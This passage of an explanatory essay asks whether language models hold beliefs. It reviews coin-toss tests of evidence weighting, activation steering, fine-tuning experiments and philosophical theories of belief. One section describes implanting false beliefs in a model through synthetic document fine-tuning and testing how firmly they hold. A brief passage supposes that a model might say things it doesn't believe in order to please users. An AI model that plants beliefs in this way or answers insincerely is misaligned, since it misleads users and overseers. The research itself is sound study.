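Before testing the larger local models, Li, Wu and colleagues wrote down seven predictions based on the smaller ones. The predictions that the weight of evidence would depend on the question and on the form of the evidence held in five of six cases. More specific predictions, such as that a summary's weight would grow less than the count it states, held in only three of the eight cases they could evaluate. So the general finding is fairly secure for models of this kind, but one model's figures don't reliably predict another's.

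The three models tested with reasoning weighted the evidence nearly correctly when they reasoned before answering. They usually wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a forecast from the totals. They then gave the same 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 observations, whether the tosses came as a record or as a summary. Their answers followed the written counts even when the counts were wrong. For example, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads in a record that contained 27, and answered 41% instead of 42%.

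The strongest models in the study also did much better than the open ones. Gemini 4 Argon, with its reasoning switched off, gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 64 observations, whether it saw them as records or as a summary. Claude Opus 5.5 gave them the weight of 66, but its reasoning can't be switched off. GPT-6 Sol gave records the weight of 67 to 72 observations and summaries only 39 to 49. Outsiders can inspect only these three models' replies, so they can't tell how the models arrive at these weights.

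### Steered beliefs and re-reading

Steering shows most clearly that matching forecasts can come from different beliefs. Li, Wu and colleagues calculated the average difference between a model's activations for records of coin tosses with 75% heads and those with 25% heads. When they added this vector once, at the end of a record of 16 tosses, the forecast changed about as much as it would after a real change in the record.

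Then they added 16 new tosses. An ideal observer would keep 18/34, or 53%, of the original difference between forecasts. When real records produced the difference, Llama-3.1-8B kept 42% of it and Qwen3-8B kept 43%. When steering produced it, they kept at most 12% and 24%. A neutral passage about a town library, the same length as the new tosses, left the steered forecast in place, so the new evidence, rather than the extra text, must have undone it.

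Qwen3.8-27B behaved differently, keeping 34% to 61% of the steered difference and 29% of the natural one. Three in every four of its layers carry a running summary forward instead of attending to earlier tokens, which might explain why the edit persisted. But it is the only model of this type in the steering experiment and is also from a newer generation, so the comparison can't establish that these layers are the cause.

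Li, Wu and colleagues propose that these models recount their evidence from the text they can attend to each time they make a forecast, rather than storing a running count. The weight of a belief then depends on what the model recovers from that text. No text supports a steered belief, so the model has no evidence to recover for it when new tosses arrive. Written counts are easy to recover, which would explain why reasoning restores the correct weight.

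The researchers tested whether Llama-3.1-8B's activations contain a running count of tosses. They let the model process a record of 64 tosses normally, then prevented everything after the record from attending to the first 48. The activations for the last 16 tosses had been computed with access to all the earlier ones, so if they contained a running count, hiding the first 48 should have made little difference. Instead, the weight fell from 14.4 observations to 4.2, and the record's influence on the forecast fell by about the same proportion.

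This fits what Piotrowski and colleagues found in small transformers, where attention assembles a belief from separate corrections for each earlier token. The model may still have an internal belief state when it makes a forecast, but it seems to rebuild this state from the text instead of carrying it forward. The hiding experiment used one model, and it can't rule out a separate store of weight. Adding the average difference between long and short records didn't give a short record the weight of a long one, and neither did copying activations from the end of a long record. Both failures would be expected if there is no separate store of weight, but the researchers may have looked in the wrong place.

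### What earlier tests could detect

Earlier studies asked whether language models update like an ideal observer, but mostly by comparing their current forecasts. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a consistency condition called the martingale property. Imagine an observer who has seen one head in two tosses and forecasts heads at 0.5. If the observer imagines the next toss, the forecast for the toss after it becomes 0.6 if the imagined toss is heads and 0.4 if it is tails. The average is still 0.5, as it should be, because imagining a toss provides no new evidence. In general, if $Z_i$ is the outcome of toss $i$, the condition is

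$$P(Z_{n+1} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n) = P(Z_{n+k} = z \mid z_1, \dots, z_n)$$

for every $k$ greater than zero. The forecast for the next toss must equal the current forecast for any later one. A language model can violate this condition if it generates outcomes, reads them back as evidence and drifts towards a different forecast. Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug trial with 100 patients. If a company has results for 50 of them and uses a language model to fill in the rest, the conclusion shouldn't depend on which patient the model fills in first.

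Falck and colleagues gave six models 50 coin tosses and had them generate more. When the models generated 25, most stayed within the range expected of an ideal observer, although GPT-4 often did not. When they generated 100, they left that range more often. Most models also failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on short reports of patients' symptoms. Falck and colleagues conclude that these models don't learn from examples in a Bayesian way, but they also point out that small errors accumulate over a long run. If a model had a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it would go wrong at least once in 22% of runs of 25 steps and in 63% of runs of 100. Failures in long runs are therefore weaker evidence against Bayesian updating than failures in short ones.

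Passing the martingale test is also weak evidence. A system that always forecasts 50% passes perfectly, because the tosses it generates never change its forecast. The test checks whether a system treats its own generated tosses as new evidence. To measure how much real evidence changes the forecast, the assessor has to show the system real tosses.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave models real evidence and reached a more favourable conclusion. All the models initially expected heads too often. Those without chat training gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80% even when the text stated a different bias. After the models saw some tosses, their forecasts changed broadly as Bayes' rule requires, and the researchers attribute most of the remaining error to poor priors.

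Gupta and colleagues' own measurements complicate this conclusion. In one experiment, the chance of heads fell from 75% to 25% halfway through 100 tosses. To match the models' forecasts, they had to assume that each new toss reduced the influence of all the earlier ones by a factor $\gamma$. The best-fitting values of $\gamma$ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. With a constant factor, a record of any length can't have more influence than $1/(1-\gamma)$ new tosses, which is about eight for Llama-3.1-8B, with a $\gamma$ of 0.88. Discounting old tosses this way would be poor updating if the chance of heads never changed, but it is sensible for an observer who suspects that it might. The text in this experiment didn't rule out a change, whereas Li, Wu and colleagues told their models that the chance of heads was fixed.

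*BayesBench* (2026) gave models 100 tosses, one per message, and compared their forecasts with $(k+1)/(n+2)$. The forecasts usually moved in the right direction, but those of smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while those of larger models frequently moved far too close to 0% or 100%.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe steering and evidence with a single formula. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example answers in the style of a persona, such as a narcissist, and measured how likely it was to continue in that style. In their account, examples act as evidence for the persona and steering changes its prior. On the scale of log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), the two effects simply add up:

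$$\log \frac{P(\text{persona})}{P(\text{not persona})} = b_0 + b_1 s + b_2 N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the steering, $N$ is the number of examples, and $b_0$, $b_1$, $b_2$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. Suppose the log-odds start at −4, a credence of about 2%. Without steering, the examples have to add 4 before the persona's probability reaches 50%. If steering adds 2, the examples only have to add 2. Probabilities change fastest with log-odds near 50%, so a few more examples or slightly stronger steering can switch the model's behaviour abruptly. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

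This success is compatible with the steered beliefs that vanished after 16 tosses, because the two experiments steered in different ways. Bigelow and colleagues kept applying the vector while the model read the examples. When Li, Wu and colleagues did the same with Llama-3.1-8B, the new tosses didn't remove the effect of steering either. Experiments of this kind can't show whether the model would retain the belief once the steering stopped.

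### When a surprising update is reasonable

An assessor who assumes the wrong prior can mistake correct updating for irrationality, as in the earlier example with two coins. After 12 heads in 16 tosses, an observer whose prior is centred on 50% and worth 100 tosses should move only to 53%, or (50 + 12) / 116, while the observer with a uniform prior should move to 72%, or 13/18. But Llama-3.1-8B, given no earlier evidence about the coin, updated its estimate as if its prior were worth 887 tosses, which is hard to justify when the coin's bias is supposed to be unknown.

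The weight measurement largely avoids this problem because a firmer prior reduces the influence of the old and new tosses by the same factor. An ideal observer therefore still has a weight of 64 after 64 tosses, however firm its prior. If a system's belief barely changes but its weight is right, it probably has a firm prior. A wrong weight means that the system is treating the two sets of tosses inconsistently.

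Distrust of a source can produce an even stranger pattern. Suppose a source reports that the chance of heads is 25%, and an observer gives the source a 95% chance of being right. If the source is wrong, the report is uninformative and the observer would forecast 50%. The observer's overall forecast is 0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 26%. A second observer, who has seen 16 heads in 64 tosses, also forecasts 26%. The table shows how each observer should respond to 16 new tosses.

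| New tosses | Forecast after the source's report | Forecast after 64 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 4 heads in 16 | 25% | 26% |
| 8 heads in 16 | 28% | 30% |
| 12 heads in 16 | 72% | 35% |

After 8 heads, the observer who relied on the report hardly changes the forecast. After 12, the observer almost entirely discounts the report, because so many heads would be very unlikely if it were true. Both responses follow from Bayes' rule, though someone who knew only the forecasts might call the observer stubborn in one case and gullible in the other. Of the six models that Li, Wu and colleagues ran locally, only Qwen3-32B both gave less weight to an unreliable source's claim from the start and dropped that claim when the tosses contradicted it.

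Instructions can also make it hard to tell what a model believes. If a user tells a model to treat the chance of heads as exactly 55% whatever the tosses show, a model that keeps answering 55% is following the instruction. All six models did this when asked about 100 tosses, but four revised their answers when asked about the next toss. Those four seemed more responsive to evidence, but they were disobeying the instruction. An assessor can separate obedience from belief by withdrawing the instruction and repeating the question, or by asking the model what chance it would estimate from the tosses alone.

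### Claims that contradict what a model has learned

Sources and instructions also matter when a claim conflicts with what the model learned in training. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models false claims, such as that the capital of France is New York, and tracked the two competing answers while the models reasoned. They inserted activations from the reasoning into a separate run of the same model, had it describe what the activations represented, and recorded whether "Paris" or "New York" appeared in the description. They measured dominance as the share of activations that yielded the answer from training minus the share that yielded the false answer, so a positive value means the answer from training dominates. The table gives the median for each condition.

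| What the model reads before the question | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No claim | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the other answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim alone | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The claim, from an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The claim, with an order to trust its own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| The claim, with an order to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

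All the values move in the expected direction, and a claim has a much larger effect than a neutral mention. But the reliability of the source matters less than the instruction. In Gemma, the encyclopedia and the Reddit post differ by 0.18, while the two instructions differ by 0.48. The lowest value comes from the instruction to defer to the user, so the measure apparently responds to obedience as well as to evidence. It may also respond to topic, because a model that writes a paragraph about why the user is wrong to name New York still has to represent New York. Averaging over many activations reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

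To check whether dominance affects the answer, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues amplified the representation of the answer that the model hadn't chosen. This moved the final probabilities in the intended direction in 67% to 85% of cases, depending on the model and task, compared with 50% expected by chance. Any shift in that direction counted, even if the model's answer stayed the same. The experiment is evidence that these representations causally affect the model's output, but it doesn't measure how much contrary evidence a belief can withstand.

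### Changing the weights instead of the context

These experiments all changed a model's input or activations, but not its weights. If a user convinces a model that a bridge has closed, a new conversation with the same model starts without that information unless some external memory supplies it. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effects carry over to every later conversation. A system could be good at one kind of revision and bad at the other, so an assessor should test them separately.

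Developers can implant a false belief in a model through synthetic document fine-tuning. They have a language model write many articles, reports and other texts that treat a false claim as true, then train the target model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deeply models hold the resulting beliefs. It checked whether the claim affected answers to related questions, whether it survived direct challenges and the model's own scrutiny, and whether probes showed that the model represented it in the same way as ordinary knowledge. Fine-tuning often implanted beliefs that passed these tests, while prompting and direct edits to a model's weights implanted them less deeply. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge about the world remained fragile even after fine-tuning.

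Whether a model keeps a claim when challenged is an ambiguous sign of how well it holds the belief. A model that drops a claim as soon as a user asks "Are you sure?" never held it firmly, but if it keeps the claim after reading strong evidence against it, the belief is firm because it doesn't respond to evidence. An assessor needs to use both kinds of challenge, and to test some ordinary facts in the same way for comparison. Suppose three reliable reports persuade a model that a real museum has moved, but thirty don't persuade it that an implanted claim about another museum is false. Fine-tuning has then made the implanted belief more rigid than the model's ordinary beliefs.

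Implanted claims may also fail to change a model's related beliefs. For example, a model that has come to believe that astronomers discovered a new planet in 2025 should also think it more likely that publishers will update astronomy textbooks in 2026. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used probes to test for this kind of change in Llama 3 models. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of a model's answers to closely related questions, but not its answers to more distant ones or its behaviour on other tasks. Fine-tuning on political conversations did affect other tasks. A shift in sentiment isn't the same as a belief in a specific fact, so these results don't contradict those of Slocum and colleagues, but they are a reason to test what a model does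 as well as what it answers.

If 80,000 documents all derive from one claim, an ideal observer should treat them as roughly one report, but training rewards a model for predicting the documents, wherever they came from. Assessors therefore shouldn't treat fine-tuning as a large amount of evidence and compare the model directly with an ideal observer. They can still measure the weight of the resulting belief by giving the fine-tuned model new evidence in a conversation. Li, Wu and colleagues suggest fine-tuning two copies of a model until they make the same forecast, one on examples that resemble evidence and the other directly on the target probability, and then giving both the same contradictory evidence. Nobody yet knows whether the two copies would revise their forecasts at the same rate.

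## Deciding whether responsiveness to evidence is enough for belief

A test with coin tosses measures predictive responsiveness, or how well a system's forecasts follow the evidence. When philosophers say that beliefs are evidence-responsive, they mean instead that a believer has the capacity to revise them rationally in response to evidence, even if the believer sometimes fails to. One question is whether a state can be a belief without this capacity. Another is whether a system that responds well to evidence must have beliefs. Even a device as simple as a thermostat responds to its surroundings, which gives us reason to doubt this.

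### Must a belief be open to revision?

The philosopher Grace Helton argues in *The Revisability View of Belief* that anyone who has a belief must be able to revise it rationally when they have strong enough evidence against it. They are able to do so if the evidence would lead to revision in at least some possible situations in which their psychological mechanisms are the same as now. Accidental revisions don't count as rational. For example, someone who believes that there are no aliens might read in a reliable newspaper that the government has caught one. Dropping the belief on the strength of the report would be rational, but losing it because they fell off a chair in shock and hit their head would not. How the belief arose doesn't matter, so people can have beliefs that they formed for bad reasons.

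Her argument has three steps.

1. If someone has strong evidence against a belief, rationality requires them to revise it (though other evidence may outweigh this requirement).
2. Rationality can require only what a person is able to do.
3. So anyone who has a belief is able to revise it in response to such evidence.

Helton supports the first step by comparing beliefs with idle thoughts. If you believe there is fruit on the kitchen table and then find the bowl empty, you ought to change your mind. But if you idly imagine during a dull talk that you rule Sweden, you have no duty to stop, even though you have excellent evidence that you don't rule it. She supports the second step by pointing out that we don't call people who can't read Mandarin irrational for missing a contradiction between a Mandarin text and its translation.

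Carolina Flores, in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, rejects the first step because animals have beliefs and it makes little sense to tell a bee what it ought to believe. Flores reaches a similar conclusion by asking what we use the concept of belief for. People need to know which of each other's attitudes they can change by offering evidence, rather than by bullying or appealing to emotion. When we call an attitude a belief, we tell others that evidence is worth offering, which would be misleading if the person could not respond to it.

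One can object to both arguments that we also use the concept of belief to predict what people will do, and that an attitude no evidence could change would serve that purpose just as well. Flores accepts this use but replies that we also predict behaviour from desires, so prediction alone can't explain why we single out beliefs.

### Delusions and fixed ideas

One objection is that people often keep their beliefs whatever the evidence. Helton and Flores reply that something can mask a capacity without removing it. A glass wrapped in thick padding doesn't break when someone drops it, but it is still fragile. Similarly, strong emotion or inattention can stop a person from revising a belief even though they have the capacity to.

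Helton cites an experiment on entrenched opinions about neuro-enhancement, the use of medicine to improve the abilities of healthy people. Schwind and colleagues asked participants for their opinion, described four arguments on each side, and let them choose one to read. People tended to choose an argument they already agreed with, and their opinions hardly changed. Participants became more moderate when the researchers encouraged them to read an argument against their opinion, so they had been able to respond to the evidence they avoided.

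Clinical delusions are a harder case. Flores argues that people with delusions can respond to evidence. Many of them work hard to avoid evidence against the delusion, which would be pointless if it couldn't affect them, and cognitive behavioural therapy fairly often leads patients to abandon a delusion in response to evidence. The masks that hide this capacity may include strange experiences that seem to confirm the delusion, and the pain of admitting that something has gone badly wrong. But the success of therapy in many patients doesn't show that every patient has the capacity. Supposing a hidden mask could also protect the theory from any counterexample, so the reply is convincing only when someone can name the mask, remove it and observe the revision, as in the experiment on neuro-enhancement.

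Helton also describes an attitude with no such capacity. A woman learns from good evidence that her local farmers' market is on Fridays, but a small brain lesion then leaves her unable to revise this one idea. When the market moves to Sunday, she reads flyers about the change and even visits on a Sunday, but she still turns up every Friday and tells anyone who asks that the market is on Fridays. Helton and Flores both conclude that her idea is no longer a belief. To make this less surprising, Helton points out that attitudes other than belief can also guide action, lead to sincere assertions or support inferences. Someone who pretends to be an elephant, for example, acts on the pretence. So none of these features is enough by itself for belief, but the woman's idea has all of them, and a pretender would soon stop if the pretence meant going without food. Flores acknowledges a weaker alternative,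 on which beliefs are typically responsive to evidence but don't have to be.

Even an ideal observer can have a credence that no evidence will change. If the credence in $H$ is exactly 1, then $P(E)$ equals $P(E \mid H)$, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H) \times 1}{P(E)} = 1$$

for any evidence the observer considers possible. Flores suggests that we could either deny that such a certainty is a belief or say that it is irrational to be that certain.

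An assessor can look for masks directly in an AI system. An instruction to treat a coin's chance of heads as 55% is a plausible mask, because the assessor can withdraw it. A claim that developers have implanted by fine-tuning is harder to classify, because it is in the weights, and we hold the weights fixed when we ask what the model is able to do. If an implanted claim were completely rigid, Helton would not call it a belief. The assessor would still need to report it, since it could affect the model's behaviour as much as any belief.

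A critic could use Helton's view against language models whose weights stay fixed while people use them, arguing that a model can't change its mind if its weights can't change. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that models do learn from the text in front of them. They use the distinction between occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment, and dispositional beliefs, which people keep even when asleep. A model's occurrent beliefs would be in its activations, which change as it reads new evidence. The information in its weights doesn't respond to that evidence, so on Helton's view it might guide the activations without being a belief.

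This reply depends on what we take the believer to be, because Helton requires the revision to happen in the same subject that has the belief. If the believer is one conversation, a correction in that conversation counts. If it is the model as a whole, the correction does not carry over to the next conversation. Further training can change the weights, but it isn't clear whether that is more like changing a belief by reading the newspaper or by the blow to the head.

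### Five cases of responding to evidence

Helton does not claim that revisability is sufficient for belief. A simpler device can meet her condition more easily, because the condition concerns only evidence available to the subject. A thermostat, for example, receives one kind of evidence and responds to it every time. We would need further conditions to exclude thermostats, and the table lists four, with a way to test for each.

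| Condition | What it requires | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Use in action | The state guides what the system does | Alter the state and see whether the behaviour changes to match |
| Many inferences | The state can support conclusions on different subjects | Alter the state and ask about its indirect consequences |
| Possibility of error | The state can be false about the world | Give misleading evidence, then better evidence from another source |
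| Commitment | The system relies on the state outside a game or an exercise | End the exercise and offer a decision that depends on the state |

In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as it warms and switches off the heating. The strip's state guides an action, so the condition that beliefs guide action doesn't exclude the thermostat. A better reason to exclude it is that it has no clear way of being wrong. If someone holds a match near the strip in a cold room, the heating goes off. We could call this a false belief that the room is warm or a correct response to a warm strip, and nothing about the thermostat favours either description. If the device had another sensor across the room and ignored the strip when the two disagreed, we would have some reason to say that its state was about the room.

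Flores uses a similar case to set a lower limit for belief. Some caterpillars find food by climbing trees towards the light. If someone puts a lamp at the foot of the tree, the caterpillars climb down and starve. A caterpillar turns towards the light because its legs move more slowly on the side where its eye receives more light, and it can't take account of anything else. Bees, by contrast, seem to update a map of their surroundings when another bee dances to show them where to find pollen. Flores thinks this is probably enough to meet the condition.

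**A Kalman filter.** This is a standard method for tracking an object from noisy readings. It keeps an estimate of the object's position and a variance, which measures its uncertainty. Suppose the filter predicts that an aircraft is 100 km away, with a variance of 4, and a radar whose errors have a variance of 2 gives a reading of 106 km. The filter closes 4/(4 + 2), or two-thirds, of the gap:

$$100 + \tfrac{2}{3}(106 - 100) = 104 \text{ km}$$

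The variance falls to a third of its old value, or about 1.33. If the aircraft's motion follows a linear rule and the errors follow bell curves, this is exactly the update that Bayes' rule requires, so no system could respond better to the reading.

The estimate can also be false, as when an echo from a hill puts the aircraft in the wrong place until later readings correct the error. If the filter is connected to an autopilot, its estimate guides action. The filter differs from a believer mainly in the range of inferences it can make. It can predict where the aircraft will be in a minute, but not whether the passengers will miss their trains. An assessor can test how wide a range of inferences a system draws from an estimate, but no experiment can determine how wide that range must be for the estimate to be a belief. Engineers could connect the filter to programs for collision warnings, fuel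 and timetables, and its estimate would become a little more like a belief with each connection.

A lookup table could list every sequence of up to ten coin tosses, including the empty one, with an ideal observer's forecast beside each. It would have 2,047 rows. Testing its forecasts for these sequences could not distinguish it from a program that keeps a running count, but changing its contents could. If someone changes the table's forecast after "heads, heads, tails" from 0.60 to 0.90, its forecast after one more head is still 0.67. Changing the program's running count would affect all its later forecasts. The table has no state that supports several conclusions, so the condition about inferences excludes it. An assessor needs access to the inside of the system to test this.

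People can draw many inferences from a supposition they don't believe. A geometry student may suppose that a triangle has four sides in order to prove that none does. People can also respond to evidence within a supposition. A detective who supposes for argument's sake that the butler is guilty may use each new clue to work out where the butler would have hidden the knife.

Flores proposes a test that excludes such attitudes. Under this test, an attitude isn't a belief if someone could receive evidence against it, with nothing masking their capacity to respond, and still not rationally update it. Someone marking essays at home can keep imagining they are on a tropical holiday while their beliefs match what they see around them. They could adjust what they imagine to fit the evidence if they wanted to, but beliefs respond without such a decision. The detective's supposition can likewise persist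 after proof that the butler was abroad. It lacks commitment, which an assessor could test for by ending the exercise and asking the detective whom to arrest. With a language model, the assessor can withdraw the instruction to suppose something, then give the model a decision that depends on whether the supposition is true.

A language model playing a ship's captain may read a message that the harbour has closed, revise the captain's plan and explain it to the crew. Each step can be a correct response to the evidence in the story. Within the story, the captain's view that the harbour has closed guides action and supports inferences, and it is false if the message was a trick. Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) connects chatbots in general with make-believe.

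The assessor can apply the commitment test here too, by stopping the story and asking the model to book a real crossing from the same harbour. If the model treats the harbour as open, at most the captain believed it was closed. But developers also trained the model to play its usual role of helpful assistant, so a sceptic could call the assistant another character. The test can show whether information from one role affects what the model does in another, but not which role, if any, expresses the model's own beliefs.

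### What the main theories imply

Philosophical theories of belief differ on which of these conditions matter. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) applies several of these theories to AI systems.

Interpretationists hold that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that make sense as the behaviour of a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett counts any system as a believer if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as such an agent. Davidson holds that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker believes. Critics object that interpretationism makes even a thermometer a believer. Dennett replies that attributing beliefs to a system must explain it better than describing its physics or design would. This requirement excludes the thermostat, because its bending strip explains everything it does. It probably excludes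 the Kalman filter too, since the filter's equations predict every estimate exactly.

The finding that one inferred credence can predict many of a language model's decisions supports an interpretationist case that the model has beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein think the biggest threat to that case is that a slight change in wording can make a model behave very differently. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that one instance wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Or the model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it doesn't believe to achieve it. The second reply needs independent evidence, because almost any answer could be explained as an attempt to please someone. An assessor would have to predict in advance which answer would please a particular user, and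 what the model would do when it had no one to please.

Dispositionalists identify a belief with a set of tendencies. In Robert Stalnaker's version, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if that belief and your others were true. The assessor therefore has to work out beliefs and desires together. A person who carries an umbrella might believe that it will rain and want to stay dry, or believe that it will be sunny and want shade.

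Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents, which are language models with a memory and a planning routine, meet this standard. One agent, in a simulated town called Smallville, had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what they would like to do there and used their answers in its plans. This impressive behaviour supports a case about belief in general, but it is weaker evidence about beliefs held in vectors, because the program stores each agent's observations as sentences in a file that anyone could read, and selects which ones to give to the language model.

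Eric Schwitzgebel includes conscious experience among the tendencies that make up a belief. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will feel surprised to find none. On his account, a system with the right behaviour and reasoning but no experiences would be a borderline case. Researchers call a video model's prediction error "surprise", but that error can't establish that the model feels anything, so the methods described so far can't test this part of the theory.

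Representationalists think belief requires an internal state that represents the world and has the right effects on reasoning and action. Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions on representation from different philosophical theories and argue that language models meet all of them.

| Condition on the internal state | Example of the evidence |
|---|---|
| It carries information about the world | Probes recover the board from Othello-GPT's activations |
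| It helps to cause the system's behaviour | Editing the board in those activations changes the predicted moves |
| It takes part in reasoning that resembles everyday human reasoning | GPT-4 judges whether an object is a mop in much the same way as people do |
| Its structure mirrors the structure of what it represents | GPT-3 extends examples of some directions to others |
| It has a function that arose through selection | Training favours weights that reduce prediction errors |

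In the mop experiment, Musker and Pavlick described objects and varied their physical structure, their use, the user's goal and the maker's purpose. For GPT-4, as for people, structure and use affected judgements more than the maker's purpose did. They were cautious about concluding that GPT-4 has a causal model of mops, because they had only its answers. In the experiment on directions, Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1, and labelled examples only for northerly and easterly directions. GPT-3 could then label southerly and westerly positions. It also succeeded when they rotated the grids so that the words no longer had their usual meanings, which makes it unlikely that it had memorised the answers.

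A thermostat can meet some of the conditions, so meeting those is little evidence of belief. Its strip carries information about temperature and causes the heating to switch off, and a designer selected it for that purpose. The conditions on reasoning and structure are more demanding, and the evidence that language models meet them is mixed. For example, the networks that gave almost perfect taxi directions had incoherent street maps. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but that whether they have beliefs and desires is still open, because a belief also has to guide action in a stable way. They expect representationalists to make faster progress than interpretationists, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model. Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards are one way to assess what researchers find there.

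In the 2026 version of the paper, Goldstein and Levinstein leave another possibility for others to examine. Language models may be so unlike the minds we know that there is no fact about whether our existing concept of belief applies to them. We might then need to redesign the concept.

### Do distributed networks have separate beliefs?

If every part of a network helps store everything the network has learned, there may be no particular state that is its belief about Paris. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) based an argument on this in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. (William Ramsey is not the F. P. Ramsey who compared beliefs to maps.) *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* calls their argument the most widely debated of its kind. It leads to eliminativism, the view that beliefs don't exist.

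According to Ramsey and colleagues, everyday psychology assumes what they call propositional modularity, which means that beliefs are separate states that have meanings and can each cause other beliefs and actions. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service. The butler claims to have slept at the hotel and returned by that train, so either fact is enough to show that he is lying. We assume that the question of which fact Clouseau used to reach that conclusion has an answer.

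Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small network, Network A, to judge whether 16 statements such as "dogs have fur" were true. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, which had to be above 0.9 for true statements and below 0.1 for false ones. After training, every judgement depended on many of the weights, each of which also affected many other judgements. They argued that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of a particular statement played a causal role in its answer.

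Network B learned the same 16 statements as Network A, plus one more. Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no identifiable part of the difference corresponded to the extra statement. Both networks stored the information that dogs have fur, and countless others with different training would too. But Ramsey and colleagues could find nothing that these networks had in common in their units and weights. "Believes that dogs have fur" would then not name a genuine psychological kind. The networks had learned more than a list, since Network A correctly accepted "cats have legs", which was not in its training data.

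Ramsey and colleagues argued only that if human memory works like these networks, then people don't have beliefs. Someone who is sure that people have beliefs can conclude that human memory works differently. The same reply isn't available for AI systems, because their developers built them as networks with distributed weights, so the argument applies to them directly if it is sound.

Some philosophers reply that everyday psychology makes no assumptions about how the brain stores information. Others argue that pieces of information can be spread over many numbers and still have separate effects. The later experiments, including the edits to single squares of Othello-GPT's board, mostly support the second reply. Meng and colleagues, whom Goldstein and Levinstein cite, located and edited individual factual associations in GPT models. Ramsey and colleagues described their networks only in terms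 of units and weights, and so left out directions in activation space.

An experiment could also answer the question about Clouseau if it were asked about a language model. Suppose a model is given the same story and infers that the butler is lying. An assessor could patch the activations to represent the hotel as open, then restore them and patch them to represent the train as running. If only the second change stops the model from inferring that the butler is lying, the inference depended on the train. If neither change has an effect alone but both together do, either fact was enough.

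These results show that Ramsey and colleagues' argument fails as a general claim about distributed networks, but they don't show that every belief is separate. When Ehrlich and colleagues edited a network's belief about one agent, they sometimes damaged its belief about the other, so an assessor still has to find out which beliefs can be separated in a given model. If beliefs are like a map, complete separation isn't desirable, because moving a mountain on a map should change its distance from the coast.

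### A system trained to predict words

Shanahan (2022) warns in *Talking About Large Language Models* that the better language models become at imitating human language, the more tempting it is to think of them as like us, and that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" strengthen the temptation. He recommends that we keep reminding ourselves how the systems work. When a model answers "the Nile" to a question about Egypt's longest river, it has calculated which words are likely to come next. A sceptic can argue that this calculation need not involve any belief about rivers.

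A stronger version of this scepticism, which Emily Bender and colleagues made famous with the phrase "stochastic parrots", holds that language models only reproduce statistical patterns without any understanding. Goldstein and Levinstein reply, as Herrmann and Levinstein do, that a model's training goal doesn't determine how the model reaches it. They add that the argument would also count against people, who learn by recognising patterns too, yet we don't deny that people understand things. These replies answer Bender and colleagues better than they answer Shanahan. His advice about language is still sensible if some models turn out to have beliefs, because people may read a human point of view into fluent text either way.

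Other sceptics say that a model trained only on text has no connection to the things its words are about. Bender and Koller imagine an intelligent octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the people who use it. One of them then describes a new catapult, which is unlike anything the octopus has come across. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view on whether the octopus could represent the catapult, but they point out that a sufficiently capable one could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They also doubt that a representation needs direct contact with its object. A barometer can represent a coming storm even though neither causes the other, because falling air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. The objection also doesn't apply in the same way to models that process images or control robots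 as well as text.

### Proceeding with quasi-beliefs

An assessor can predict which of two files a coding assistant will edit without first settling whether the assistant has beliefs. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers says that a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour, by a suitable method, as that of a system with the corresponding belief. Interpretationists would say that this is simply what belief is, but Chalmers leaves open whether a quasi-belief is also a belief. If the assistant quasi-believes that the current settings are in the newer file and quasi-wants to fix them, we can predict that it will edit that file.

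Chalmers accepts that models are inconsistent on some subjects, but thinks they are consistent enough on others for us to attribute many quasi-beliefs to them. He attributes these quasi-beliefs to virtual entities tied to the memory of a particular conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. His view resembles Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each conversation may be a separate agent, and it fits the finding that instances of the same model can reach different credences after different reasoning.

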